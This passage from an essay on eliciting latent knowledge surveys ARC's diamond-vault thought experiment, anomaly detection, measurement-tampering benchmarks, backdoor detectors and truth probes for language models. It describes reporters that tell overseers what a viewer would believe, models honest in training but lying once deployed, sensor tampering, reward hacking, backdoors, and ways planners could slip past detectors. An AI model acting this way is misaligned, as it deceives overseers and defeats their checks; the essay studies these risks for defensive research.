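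It works as long as the predictors change gradually. But a predictor might start out modeling whole objects, as the inhabitants of the Game of Life do, and then begin to compute individual cells as well. The predictor can phase in the new method by giving it a tiny weight in the forecast, but the reporter needs a new translation. If that takes 3,000 units, it is easier to add a simulator of a person, which takes 500. The resulting reporter would translate whatever the predictor worked out the old way and answer everything else as a person would, and the owner couldn't easily tell which kind of answer they were getting.

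### Making the predictor think in human terms

For the reporters described so far, the only benefit of honesty is a better score on the questions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to make honest translation useful for forecasting as well.

In his design, the predictor has to do part of its computation inside a fixed network that imitates a person. Suppose it has 300 steps to forecast the footage. The predictor runs for 100 steps, and then an encoder translates its results into the imitated person's terms. The imitated person thinks for 100 steps, a decoder translates the result back, and the predictor runs for the last 100. To answer a question, the encoder translates the predictor's final state, and the reporter looks up the answer in the imitated person's beliefs.

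An encoder that told the imitated person only what a viewer would believe would waste a third of the thinking time and make the forecasts worse. An honest encoder would get some useful work out of those 100 steps. Turner also varied the timing and the share of steps at random, so that the encoder couldn't easily be honest when it needed help with a forecast and dishonest when the owner asked a question.

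A predictor can get useful work out of the person it imitates without being honest with them. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor tells the imitated person that the output of a computer in the corner of the room will decide what happens next, even if the vault contains no computer. The person then spends their time working out what the computer will do, which is a calculation the predictor can use.

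Turner accepted a more natural counterexample. The encoder could work out what several imaginary cameras would show and give the imitated person all that footage. This is very helpful in training, where the footage is accurate. But a plan could fool the imaginary cameras too, and then the reporter would describe the diamond as safe even though the predictor had information that it was not. Turner thought it about 90% likely that every simple design had a counterexample.

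Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much easier than translating. The contest's 197 failures therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Many clever people couldn't get around this one assumption, so it is important to know whether it is true.

### ARC's forecasts

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that 2022 would bring either real progress toward a solution or a much better understanding of the obstacles. After the contest, when ARC had spent about nine months on the problem, its researchers thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick that would solve it but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. They still considered a full worst-case solution plausible, with a probability of perhaps one third.

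The contest ended without a solution. A later review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement praised the report but said that, to the reviewer's knowledge, the problem was still unsolved.

The other half of the forecast is harder to score. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* at least stated the difficulty more precisely, using an analogy from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether a number n divides aⁿ − a for various whole numbers a. Every prime passes, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. For a randomly chosen large number, passing is good evidence that it is prime.

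Suppose someone asks an AI system for a number that passes the test and also has some unusual property. If the search covers a million primes and 100 Carmichael numbers, and one of the primes and 50 of the Carmichael numbers have the property, then 50 of the 51 acceptable answers, or 98%, are composite. Tampering is like a Carmichael number because it produces a good picture for an unusual reason, and a search with the wrong extra requirement will mostly find tampering. Better tests for primes exist, but ARC asks us to imagine a world where training can discover Fermat's test and nobody has a way to learn a stronger one.

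That is progress of a sort in understanding why the problem is hard, though a forecast is hard to get wrong when progress in either direction counts. Christiano's 25% estimate for major progress within a year looks reasonable, since an event with those odds usually doesn't happen. His 50% estimate that a worst-case solution is possible can't be scored until somebody finds one or proves that none exists.

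### Perhaps networks learn human concepts

If the predictor has a variable for the diamond, the direct translator only has to find it, and the assumption behind most of the counterexamples fails. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives a general reason to expect such variables. Most details of an object don't affect anything far away from it. The few that do are a useful summary of the object, and very different learners should arrive at roughly the same summary because it depends on how the world works. On this view, a network that forecasts footage of diamonds would form something close to our concept of a diamond, for the same reasons that we did.

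Christiano and colleagues can appeal to their worst-case standard here, and they add that it would be odd for a reporter to handle a messy real network but fail on a tidy one. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report with Christiano and Xu, made a similar point about human reasoning in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement. She said that people don't reason with Bayes nets, but that if they did, we would still want alignment to succeed. She also saw no obvious way for a builder to exploit the messier way people actually think.

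Wentworth could accept ARC's reasons for studying the worst case and still expect the vault's owner to be fine, because those reasons are not evidence that the worst case will occur.

A better reply is that people are part of the world too, and a predictor that forecasts footage with people in it can do better by learning a compact summary of what they believe. If natural abstractions make "the diamond is there" easy to find, they should also make "a viewer would think the diamond is there" easy to find. Christiano's earlier argument about pointing to people who already speak the language would then apply again. So Wentworth's hypothesis, if true, would remove the most extreme counterexamples, in which translation is hopelessly complicated, and leave a choice between two simple reporters. That would be a much easier problem, because a modest penalty or a few well-chosen labels could settle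 it. Researchers could also test the objection by searching real networks for both variables.

### Perhaps the reporter can make any answer "true"

Another objection comes from mathematical logic. Training a direct translator amounts to looking for an interpretation that makes the labels true, where an interpretation is a rule that matches words like "diamond" to parts of the predictor. There may be a great many such interpretations, and most have nothing to do with diamonds.

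Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables that are unrelated to the diamond and behave like coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels, so about 977 will match by luck. With 40 labels, the chance that even one matches is about one in a million. More labels and a penalty on complicated rules therefore eliminate most accidental interpretations.

They don't rule out an interpretation that the reporter constructs to fit a chosen answer. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. A reporter could work out what the person would say, then find a reading of the predictor's variables that makes it true. This translation would be honest only in a useless sense, since the reporter would tell the owner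 of an empty vault that the diamond was safe.

For the owner, that reporter is just another human simulator. It already fails under ARC's rules, because its answer is unambiguously wrong about the vault, even if it is true under an unusual reading of "diamond." The objection does show that a designer can't define honesty as saying only what is true under the reporter's own definitions, without some way to set those definitions.

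One suggestion is to have experts who study the insides of networks explain what particular parts of the predictor represent, and to train the reporter to explain other parts in the same way. The experts could also follow the predictor through training and record when each new concept appeared, which could help settle what the concept refers to, as a word's history does. This training at least rewards the reporter for using the predictor's structure. But the labels are still human judgments, so the reporter could learn to predict what the experts would say, even about parts they would misread. The suggestion helps only to the extent that the experts can interpret the predictor correctly in cases where an owner watching the footage would be wrong.

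### Perhaps a network has no beliefs to report

The example assumes that the predictor knows something, but it may be unclear whether a network has beliefs at all. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that the study of belief in large language models has lacked a unified theoretical foundation. They propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on some of these criteria alone.

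The criteria apply fairly naturally to the vault. An accurate variable matches the facts in cases where the predictor could be expected to get them right. A coherent one doesn't give a 90% chance that the diamond is there and also a 90% chance that it's gone. Uniformity means the predictor represents truth the same way across subjects, and use means the variable affects what the predictor does.

ARC can reply that the owner wants the predictor's information, whatever philosophers call it, and that ARC's informal signs of knowledge already cover much of the accuracy and use requirements.

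That answers the objection, but Herrmann and Levinstein's other criteria still matter to the designers. Without uniformity, a reporter could learn to read the truth on easy questions but fail on hard ones, where the predictor stores it differently. Coherence helps less, because a variable for what a viewer would believe can also be coherent. It can even be uniform, and accurate in every case the designers know how to label.

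A researcher may be able to distinguish the variable for the recording from the variable for the viewer's belief by how the predictor uses them. While an old recording is playing, the camera's output depends on the recording and not on what a viewer would think. Changing the recording variable inside the predictor should therefore change the forecast picture, while changing only the belief variable should leave it the same. This test doesn't help identify the variable for the diamond, because the picture no longer depends on that variable.

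## Asking why the camera shows a diamond

The owner may not need to find the predictor's variable for the diamond. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a safe diamond because a recording will be playing, the owner can reject plan B after learning only that the forecast has an odd cause. During 2022, ARC shifted nearly all its work on ELK to this version of the problem. This version grew out of a suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that the direct translator and the human simulator may give consistent answers for different reasons, and that designers might be able to tell those reasons apart.

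### How a picture can come to look right

An appendix on narrow elicitation in the report on the vault lists the kinds of cause the owner would want to rule out. Narrow elicitation means getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the facts they care about with footage of people who seem to be living normal, happy lives. The expected history of such footage is short: the AI system kept the people safe, they carried on as usual, and working sensors recorded them.

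But the same footage could have other causes. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera's photodetectors might have failed. The camera might work perfectly but be pointed at a moving picture. The figures on screen could be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Most of these possibilities also apply to the diamond, with a replica on the pedestal in place of the automata.

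All these histories break the usual chain of causes, and the footage still looks normal only because somebody did extra work. For example, a screen in front of the lens could show almost anything, so it shows a safe diamond only if someone makes it do so.

The reporter has to distinguish the expected history from the others, but it doesn't have to describe them. If a robber used a technique that no human has heard of, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer. That explains the robbery poorly, but the owner learns from it that the camera shows a diamond for some reason other than the expected one.

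They illustrate the limits with a man called Bob. When someone asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice, the reporter may still call it random, because people never had a further explanation in mind. When someone asks him for the capital of France, he says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that he knows it and is giving it honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word for him, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that he said "Paris" because he learned it in school.

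This doesn't cover influences that people can't tell from noise. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides to spend his time making paperclips, and nothing along the way looks wrong to him. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag this. Their tentative remedy relies on such manipulation being rare. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and almost all the versions of him who did would think the paperclips a bad outcome, so averaging over those versions would reveal the manipulated one as an outlier. They say finding out whether this is viable will take much more work.

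### Finding the normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (written by Christiano in November 2022, about joint work with Xu) proposes a procedure for checking whether a picture was produced in the expected way. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary.

The designers begin with trusted cases, where the picture shows a safe diamond because the diamond really is safe. The predictor's forecasts for these cases have a very specific pattern across the millions of pixels in each image. The cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond barely changes from one moment to the next. ARC wants an explanation, which it calls π, that starts from the finished parameters and the inputs and shows how the computation produces this pattern. This is different from explaining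 the pattern by pointing out that training matched the predictor to reality.

The contents of π depend on the predictor. A very simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that is assumed to persist. A more detailed one might represent photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, so that the diamond's persistence is a complicated consequence of the physics.

When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new input, the designers check whether π accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, they flag the case.

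Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. In the normal explanation, π, the two frames match because light reflected off the same stable atoms in both. Here they match because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way, so π doesn't apply. It wouldn't apply even if the fake were a perfect copy down to the last atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If an action did leave the normal reason intact, ARC thinks it plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

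In this plan, people choose the trusted cases but don't have to read the explanation, π, so it can stay in the predictor's own terms. This is an advantage over the direct translator, which needs a rule connecting the predictor's variables to human words. Most of the counterexamples so far make that rule hard to find.

The method also differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs. The first night with a new carpet in the vault is a strange input, but the method should not flag it if the predictor handles it in the usual way.

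ARC hopes the same procedure would catch a model that forecasts honestly throughout training in order to survive, then gives false answers once deployed. This seems less certain than catching the fake diamond, because such a model might pursue the same goal by the same reasoning in both settings. Whether its false answers count as coming from a new mechanism depends on how finely the explanation divides up the computation.

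### Allowing for tampering in the trusted cases

A messy network probably predicts a safe diamond for many separate reasons. The trusted cases might also contain a little unnoticed tampering, in which case a complete explanation would count tampering among the normal reasons.

ARC deals with both problems by choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of the trusted cases that could involve tampering or anything else bad. In the simplest version, each safe-looking picture has exactly one of N reasons, and reason k has probability pₖ. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all of these pictures:

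sum of pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

For a new input, the designers find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the forecast. If that set explains none of it, they treat the case as tampering.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 trusted pictures.

| Why the picture shows a diamond | Trusted cases | Share explained without this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 7,000 | 30% |
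| The locks stop a robber | 2,990 | 70.1% |
| Tampering that nobody noticed | 10 | 99.9% |

If ε is 0.5%, a plausibly good set of reasons must explain at least 99.5% of the cases, so it can leave out tampering but neither of the other two reasons. The method therefore flags a new picture that results from tampering and passes one that results from the locks, without the designers having to say which of the three reasons is bad.

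The result depends on ε. At 0.05%, every plausibly good set would have to include tampering, and the replayed recording would pass. At 30%, a set could leave out the locks, and the test would flag a genuine defence. In ARC's more extreme case, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond looking stable, so any single mechanism is as dispensable as tampering. The designers could choose a smaller ε, or ask for plans whose reasons occur in more normal proportions.

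The sets must also be made of general mechanisms, like terms in a sum. If a set could include or exclude individual cases at will, it could always leave out the new one, and the test would flag everything. (ARC's own sentence has such a set always explaining the new case, which seems to be a slip, since the test looks for the set that explains least.)

### What a heuristic argument is

All this assumes that someone can compute π and break it into parts. In 2022 ARC said it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and that it had written the essay mainly to show why it was looking for one.

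ARC is trying to formalise heuristic arguments rather than find proofs. Nobody expects to prove, from the parameters of a predictor that simulates physics, that a diamond present at one moment will probably be there at the next. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating things as independent until there is a reason to connect them, and a further consideration can always change the estimate. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes the hope that formalising this reasoning would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

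A small example shows what such an argument has to supply. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and the camera and the plate each look right in 90% of the predictor's forecasts. If the two were independent, both would look right in 81% of forecasts. But both look right in 90%, so 9 percentage points need explaining. The argument can account for them by adding one variable, whether the diamond is there, which is true 90% of the time and determines both readings. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals the covariance between the sensors.

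ARC's working methods, covariance propagation and cumulant propagation, carry statistics like these through a model's computation step by step. ARC also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might provide a usable notion of explanation.

Even a good definition would leave two problems. The designers must be able to tell how much of a particular forecast an explanation covers, and ARC was working on this only in a special case, where covariance propagation already predicted the model's variation on the training set accurately. They also have to find the explanation. ARC called this step quite difficult and said there was a good chance it wouldn't be possible, by this plan or any other.

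ARC was optimistic anyway, partly because its ideas for finding explanations seemed to fail only in cases where gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even from correct labels. If so, the difficulty isn't specific to this plan. That gives ARC a reason to keep working on the plan, but it doesn't help the owner of a vault whose predictor is one of those cases.

### When the unusual reason is a good one

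The more serious problem is that people sometimes want an AI system to do something for an unusual reason.

If nobody had attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, the table above would have 9,990 quiet nights, 10 cases of tampering and no cases involving the locks. A plausibly good set could then leave out the locks and still cover the same cases. If the SmartVault later stopped a real robber with a clever new defence, the test would flag this just as it would flag the recording. ARC remarks that its anomaly detection may "work too well".

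ARC points out that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do things people can't, because many plans too complicated for anyone to follow would keep the diamond on camera for the usual reason. Flagging everything new for people to review would also be enough for some purposes, but the vault needs a system that can defend against robberies unlike those in its training. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on the copy of the essay posted to the AI Alignment Forum (paulfchristiano, 2022), argued that in the typical important case, we want things done for unusual reasons.

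ARC's most interesting reply uses both the camera and the pressure plate. On a quiet night, or after a clever defence, both sensors look right because the diamond is safe. To hide a theft, a robber has to tamper with both sensors, so their readings no longer have a safe diamond as their common cause.

To exploit this, ARC adds a condition. An explanation must still cover nearly all the trusted cases in which both sensors look right, but it must also separately explain each sensor's reading on the new input. Among the explanations that meet both conditions, the test uses the one that explains the least about why the two sensors agree.

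If the new input involves tampering, an explanation can include the robber rigging the camera and the robber rigging the plate but leave out the connection between them. It then covers both readings but not their agreement, so the test flags the case. If a clever defence kept the diamond safe, the explanation must include that fact to cover the two readings. It already includes the rule that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because the trusted cases require it. It therefore covers the agreement too, and the test doesn't flag the case.

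ARC found this idea plausible for the simple kind of explanation it was working with, but set it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like. A replica with the right look and weight seems to be a problem for this idea. One object, on the plate and in front of the camera, again makes both sensors look right, and the explanation might rely on "an object like this is on the plate", which is true of both the diamond and the replica. ARC notes that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. A hardness test, for instance, would expose a glass copy. The owner would then have to judge whether the relationships they measure rule out every replica the planner could arrange.

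### A vault written in Python

Redwood Research tested some of these ideas before anyone could compute a heuristic argument. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all look good even when the desired outcome hasn't happened.

One version of the vault is a computer program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. The program prints the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the shine measurement and the description so that they always report a diamond. All three measurements look right even though the vault contains a rock.

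| Task | What the method must detect | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | An auditor's three checks on the money |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition on a list | Three features of a rewritten version |
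| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | The results of its test cases |

Each task has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where they sometimes don't. For the vault, the researchers wrote 29 kinds of simple action that never lead to successful tampering and 76 harder kinds that can. The training data had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was gone. The methods had access to the measurements but never the truth, so a classifier trained on the trusted set could learn to detect either the diamond or three positive measurements, just as training could produce either of the two reporters.

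The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Most of their methods then added a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activations.

The method that did best on the stories and the text properties uses cases where tampering failed. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures differ, which is evidence of tampering even if nobody knows what happened. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement looked good. They hoped successful tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the predictor.

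A second method trained a probe to separate trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, in the hope that the false positives would differ most from the trusted cases. A third removed from the activations whatever indicated that all the measurements would be good, then trained a probe on what was left. A fourth retrained the whole predictor, but left out the untrusted cases with all good measurements when training it to give the overall verdict.

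Roger and colleagues score a method by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On the vault, the first method scored 0.93, the second 0.91 and the fourth 0.89. A simpler version of the fourth scored 0.90, which led the researchers to doubt their explanation of why the fourth method worked.

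They compared these scores with those of a probe trained on the true labels, which serves as an upper bound. In the results section, they write that no method comes close to the upper bound on the vault, but in the summary and discussion they write that some almost match it. On the stories, the upper bound was nearly perfect, and the first method did best but was still far from perfect. The first method also beat the simple baselines on the text properties but didn't come close to the upper bound. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

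That pattern fits the reasoning behind the first method. Failed tampering leaves strong evidence in the vault and the stories, but not in the other two tasks. Four tasks are too few to confirm that reasoning, and the other two were also harder for the models to predict.

The scores are encouraging for such simple methods, but there are three reasons for caution. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results barely changed, so the methods may mostly rely on patterns in how the examples were generated. The first method also can't distinguish a robber's successful tampering from an AI system's successful defence of the sensors against a robber, since both could easily have left evidence of tampering. This is another form of the problem of the harmless new reason. Finally, nobody was trying to get past the detectors. The first method missed 3.8%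 of the fake successes, with a threshold meant to miss 5%, and a planner that searched for plans with good scores would favour the kind it missed.

Roger and colleagues explain why they didn't just ask a capable language model whether tampering had occurred. This would work on some of their tasks, and GPT-4 had supplied the true labels for the stories. But they expect that when a situation is beyond human understanding, a prompted model would tend to report that humans think there is a diamond, because its training text contains no examples of people answering the question with superhuman knowledge.

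Language models have since become good at recognising tampering in ordinary cases. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests them as detectors of reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The best three have an AUROC of 0.96, and the four stronger detectors are nearly perfect on reward tampering. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, scores 0.817 and flags 35.3% of innocent cases at the usual threshold. All of these detectors depend on what the record shows, as a viewer of the vault depends on the footage.

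### Looking for unusual processing inside a network

ARC recommended backdoors as the cleanest practical test of anomaly detection. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone trains a model to give only when the input contains a trigger. An image classifier might give the same answer, "airplane", because it has recognised an airplane or because somebody put a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. The researchers know which reason applies because they planted the trigger.

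In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) detect backdoors by making many small changes to the network's parameters. Each time, they record the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, treating the network's original answer to that input as correct. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise both losses. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's loss and the trusted losses, and a low score suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer.

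They also give a reason to expect this to work. A backdoor that interfered with normal answers would show up in ordinary tests, so a stealthy one has to depend mostly on directions in parameter space that don't affect those answers. Moving the parameters in these directions changes the loss on a triggered input but barely changes the trusted losses.

On image classifiers, the method's average defence effectiveness rating was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including in models whose makers had disguised their internal activations to defeat other detectors.

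These are strong results for planted triggers. Keenan and colleagues also report early evidence that the method picks up images unlike the trusted ones, which they count as a success. For the vault, this is both useful and a problem, because a new kind of defence is also unlike the trusted cases. In one image model, the different kinds of anomaly formed separate clusters, so the owner may be able to use the method to see that two unusual cases have different causes, but somebody would still have to work out which cluster contained the robberies.

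Results are less consistent when the unusual mechanism is a way of reasoning. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained language models to answer accurately for one named character and by an unreliable rule of thumb for another. It treated telling the two modes apart as an anomaly detection problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fitted detectors to the models' internal features on easy questions with accurate answers, then tested them on hard questions in both modes. They gave each mode 16 names because the earlier detectors seemed to have responded to the name. Detection was usually harder with more names.

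The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B, but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. These detectors had the advantage of using unlabelled test cases in advance. Detectors that had to detect the unreliable mode the first time it appeared, as the vault's owner would need to, did somewhat worse. Tasks that were hard for one detector also tended to be hard for the others, which limits what the owner could gain by combining them.

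One result is close to what ARC hoped for. The unreliable rule often gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those cases separately. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.926 when both modes gave the same answer and 0.964 when they gave different ones, so it could often detect that the model had used the wrong method even when the answer was right. But no detector worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but would need to improve before anyone relied on them when the stakes are high.

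## Language models whose answers follow an observer

A language model learns to predict text, and people write a lot of text that is false. To predict it well, the model needs information about both the facts and what various people believe, so language models are a convenient substitute for the vault's predictor. Researchers can set up cases where the truth differs from an observer's answer, then see which of the two a method recovers. How much they can learn about the vault from such an experiment depends on where the correct answers came from, and on whether a reporter that only guesses what sounds plausible would have done as well.

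### Looking for the truth without labels

If designers can't use labels to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, perhaps they should do without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for the truth inside language models using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

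Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both through the language model and record its internal activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ is the probability for the "No" text, the loss on that question is:

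[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Neither of the two terms uses a label. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 50% to everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 50%.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects ranging from the tone of film reviews to common sense. CCS answered 71.2% correctly on average, excluding one model that had already been trained on nine of the ten sets. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%.

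The researchers also tried to mislead the models with prompts that began with several questions and wrong answers. A model that imitates its context should then keep answering wrongly. The prompts had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this model at least, the activations still contained the right answers after the wrong examples had made its output less accurate.

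CCS needed the datasets' correct answers only at the end. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves its loss unchanged, so the researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

### A loss that any opinion can satisfy

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no special connection with truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let h be 1 when a question has it and 0 when it doesn't. For a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0 and the second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, so the loss is zero whatever the property is.

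Suppose the question is whether the diamond is there. The proof applies directly to plan B, where the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it.

| What the probe reads | Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is there | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Whether a viewer would think so | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Nothing, and it is always undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
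| Nothing, and it accepts every statement | 90% | 90% | 1.45 |

The loss rules out the last two probes. But a viewer who thinks the diamond is there doesn't also think it's gone, so a probe that tracks the viewer's opinion satisfies the loss as easily as one that tracks the truth.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that a weighted sum of activations can express every one of them or that training would find a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" to the end of half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels fell to 50% accuracy in judging whether the reviews were positive. Many of the CCS probes instead detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

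In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review, an opinion the researchers had chosen at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. A model with extra training in following instructions showed a similar pattern, though the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

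In a third version, the task was to pick the topic of a short text. Alice gave no opinion on that text, but the prompt included examples of her earlier answers. She was right about everything except companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods still mostly gave the right topic.

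Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about calling these probes human simulators. In the film review experiment, a probe could follow Alice without any model of her beliefs, by detecting whether the "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. This explanation fits the company experiment less easily, since Alice hadn't yet answered the final question, but there only some of the probes from one method followed her. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that CCS can't be relied on to find the truth, but weaker evidence that networks contain a distinct variable for an observer's belief.

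Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up to CCS, traces the failure to the assumption that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" is knowledge, when it might be something else.

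A probe trained on correct labels did well in all of these experiments. This offers little reassurance about the vault, because people can easily label film reviews correctly but may not be able to tell whether the diamond is still there.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether probes trained on correct labels for easy questions still follow the truth on hard ones. If the prompt contains the name Alice (not the film critic), the model gives the correct answer. If it contains the name Bob, the model follows a faulty rule. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 31 = 56 and accepts 25 + 31 = 66. In geography, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. The researchers trained eight language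 models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 quirky models, which were also used in the anomaly detection experiments with named characters.

They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using Bob's. The vault's owner would similarly have to train on easy cases and rely on the result in hard ones. The training examples are also ambiguous in the same way as the vault's. Alice's answer is both the true answer and the one the model is about to give, so a probe can fit the labels by reading either.

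To measure which one the probes had learned, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of a performance gap they recovered:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores are AUROCs, so random guessing scores 0.5. The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probing method averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

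The probes mostly followed the truth, even though nothing in their labels required it. The best method used correct labels together with pairs of texts like those in CCS. CCS recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions. This drop is disappointing because the attraction of a method without labels is that it can learn from the hard cases too. CCS did have the advantage of rarely following the model's output.

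The result depended on which layer the probe read. Probes in the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without using any of Bob's answers. They took the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as in the best layer on the kind of question it was trained on. An owner could apply the same rule without knowing what had happened in the hard cases.

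But the rule works because of how these particular networks store information. The models had learned arithmetic and geography long before the researchers taught them Bob's rules, which they did by making small changes to the parameters. When they let training change all the parameters, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest Pythia model. The wording of the questions also mattered, at least for CCS. When the prompts used a mixture of wordings, CCS's recovery on one model fell from 67% to about zero, while the best method's fell only from 87% to 83%.

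The design also can't distinguish a probe that reads the truth from one that reads "what Alice would say". Alice is always right, so both probes would score exactly the same, in Bob's prompts as well as hers. The experiment shows that a probe can do better than follow the model's output, but not that it would keep following the truth if every well-informed person were wrong. Some of the prompts are questions about what the character thinks, such as "Does Bob think that...", so the model's false answer is arguably an accurate report of what Bob thinks.

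### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Another option is to accept flawed labels and hope that a capable model won't reproduce the flaws. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

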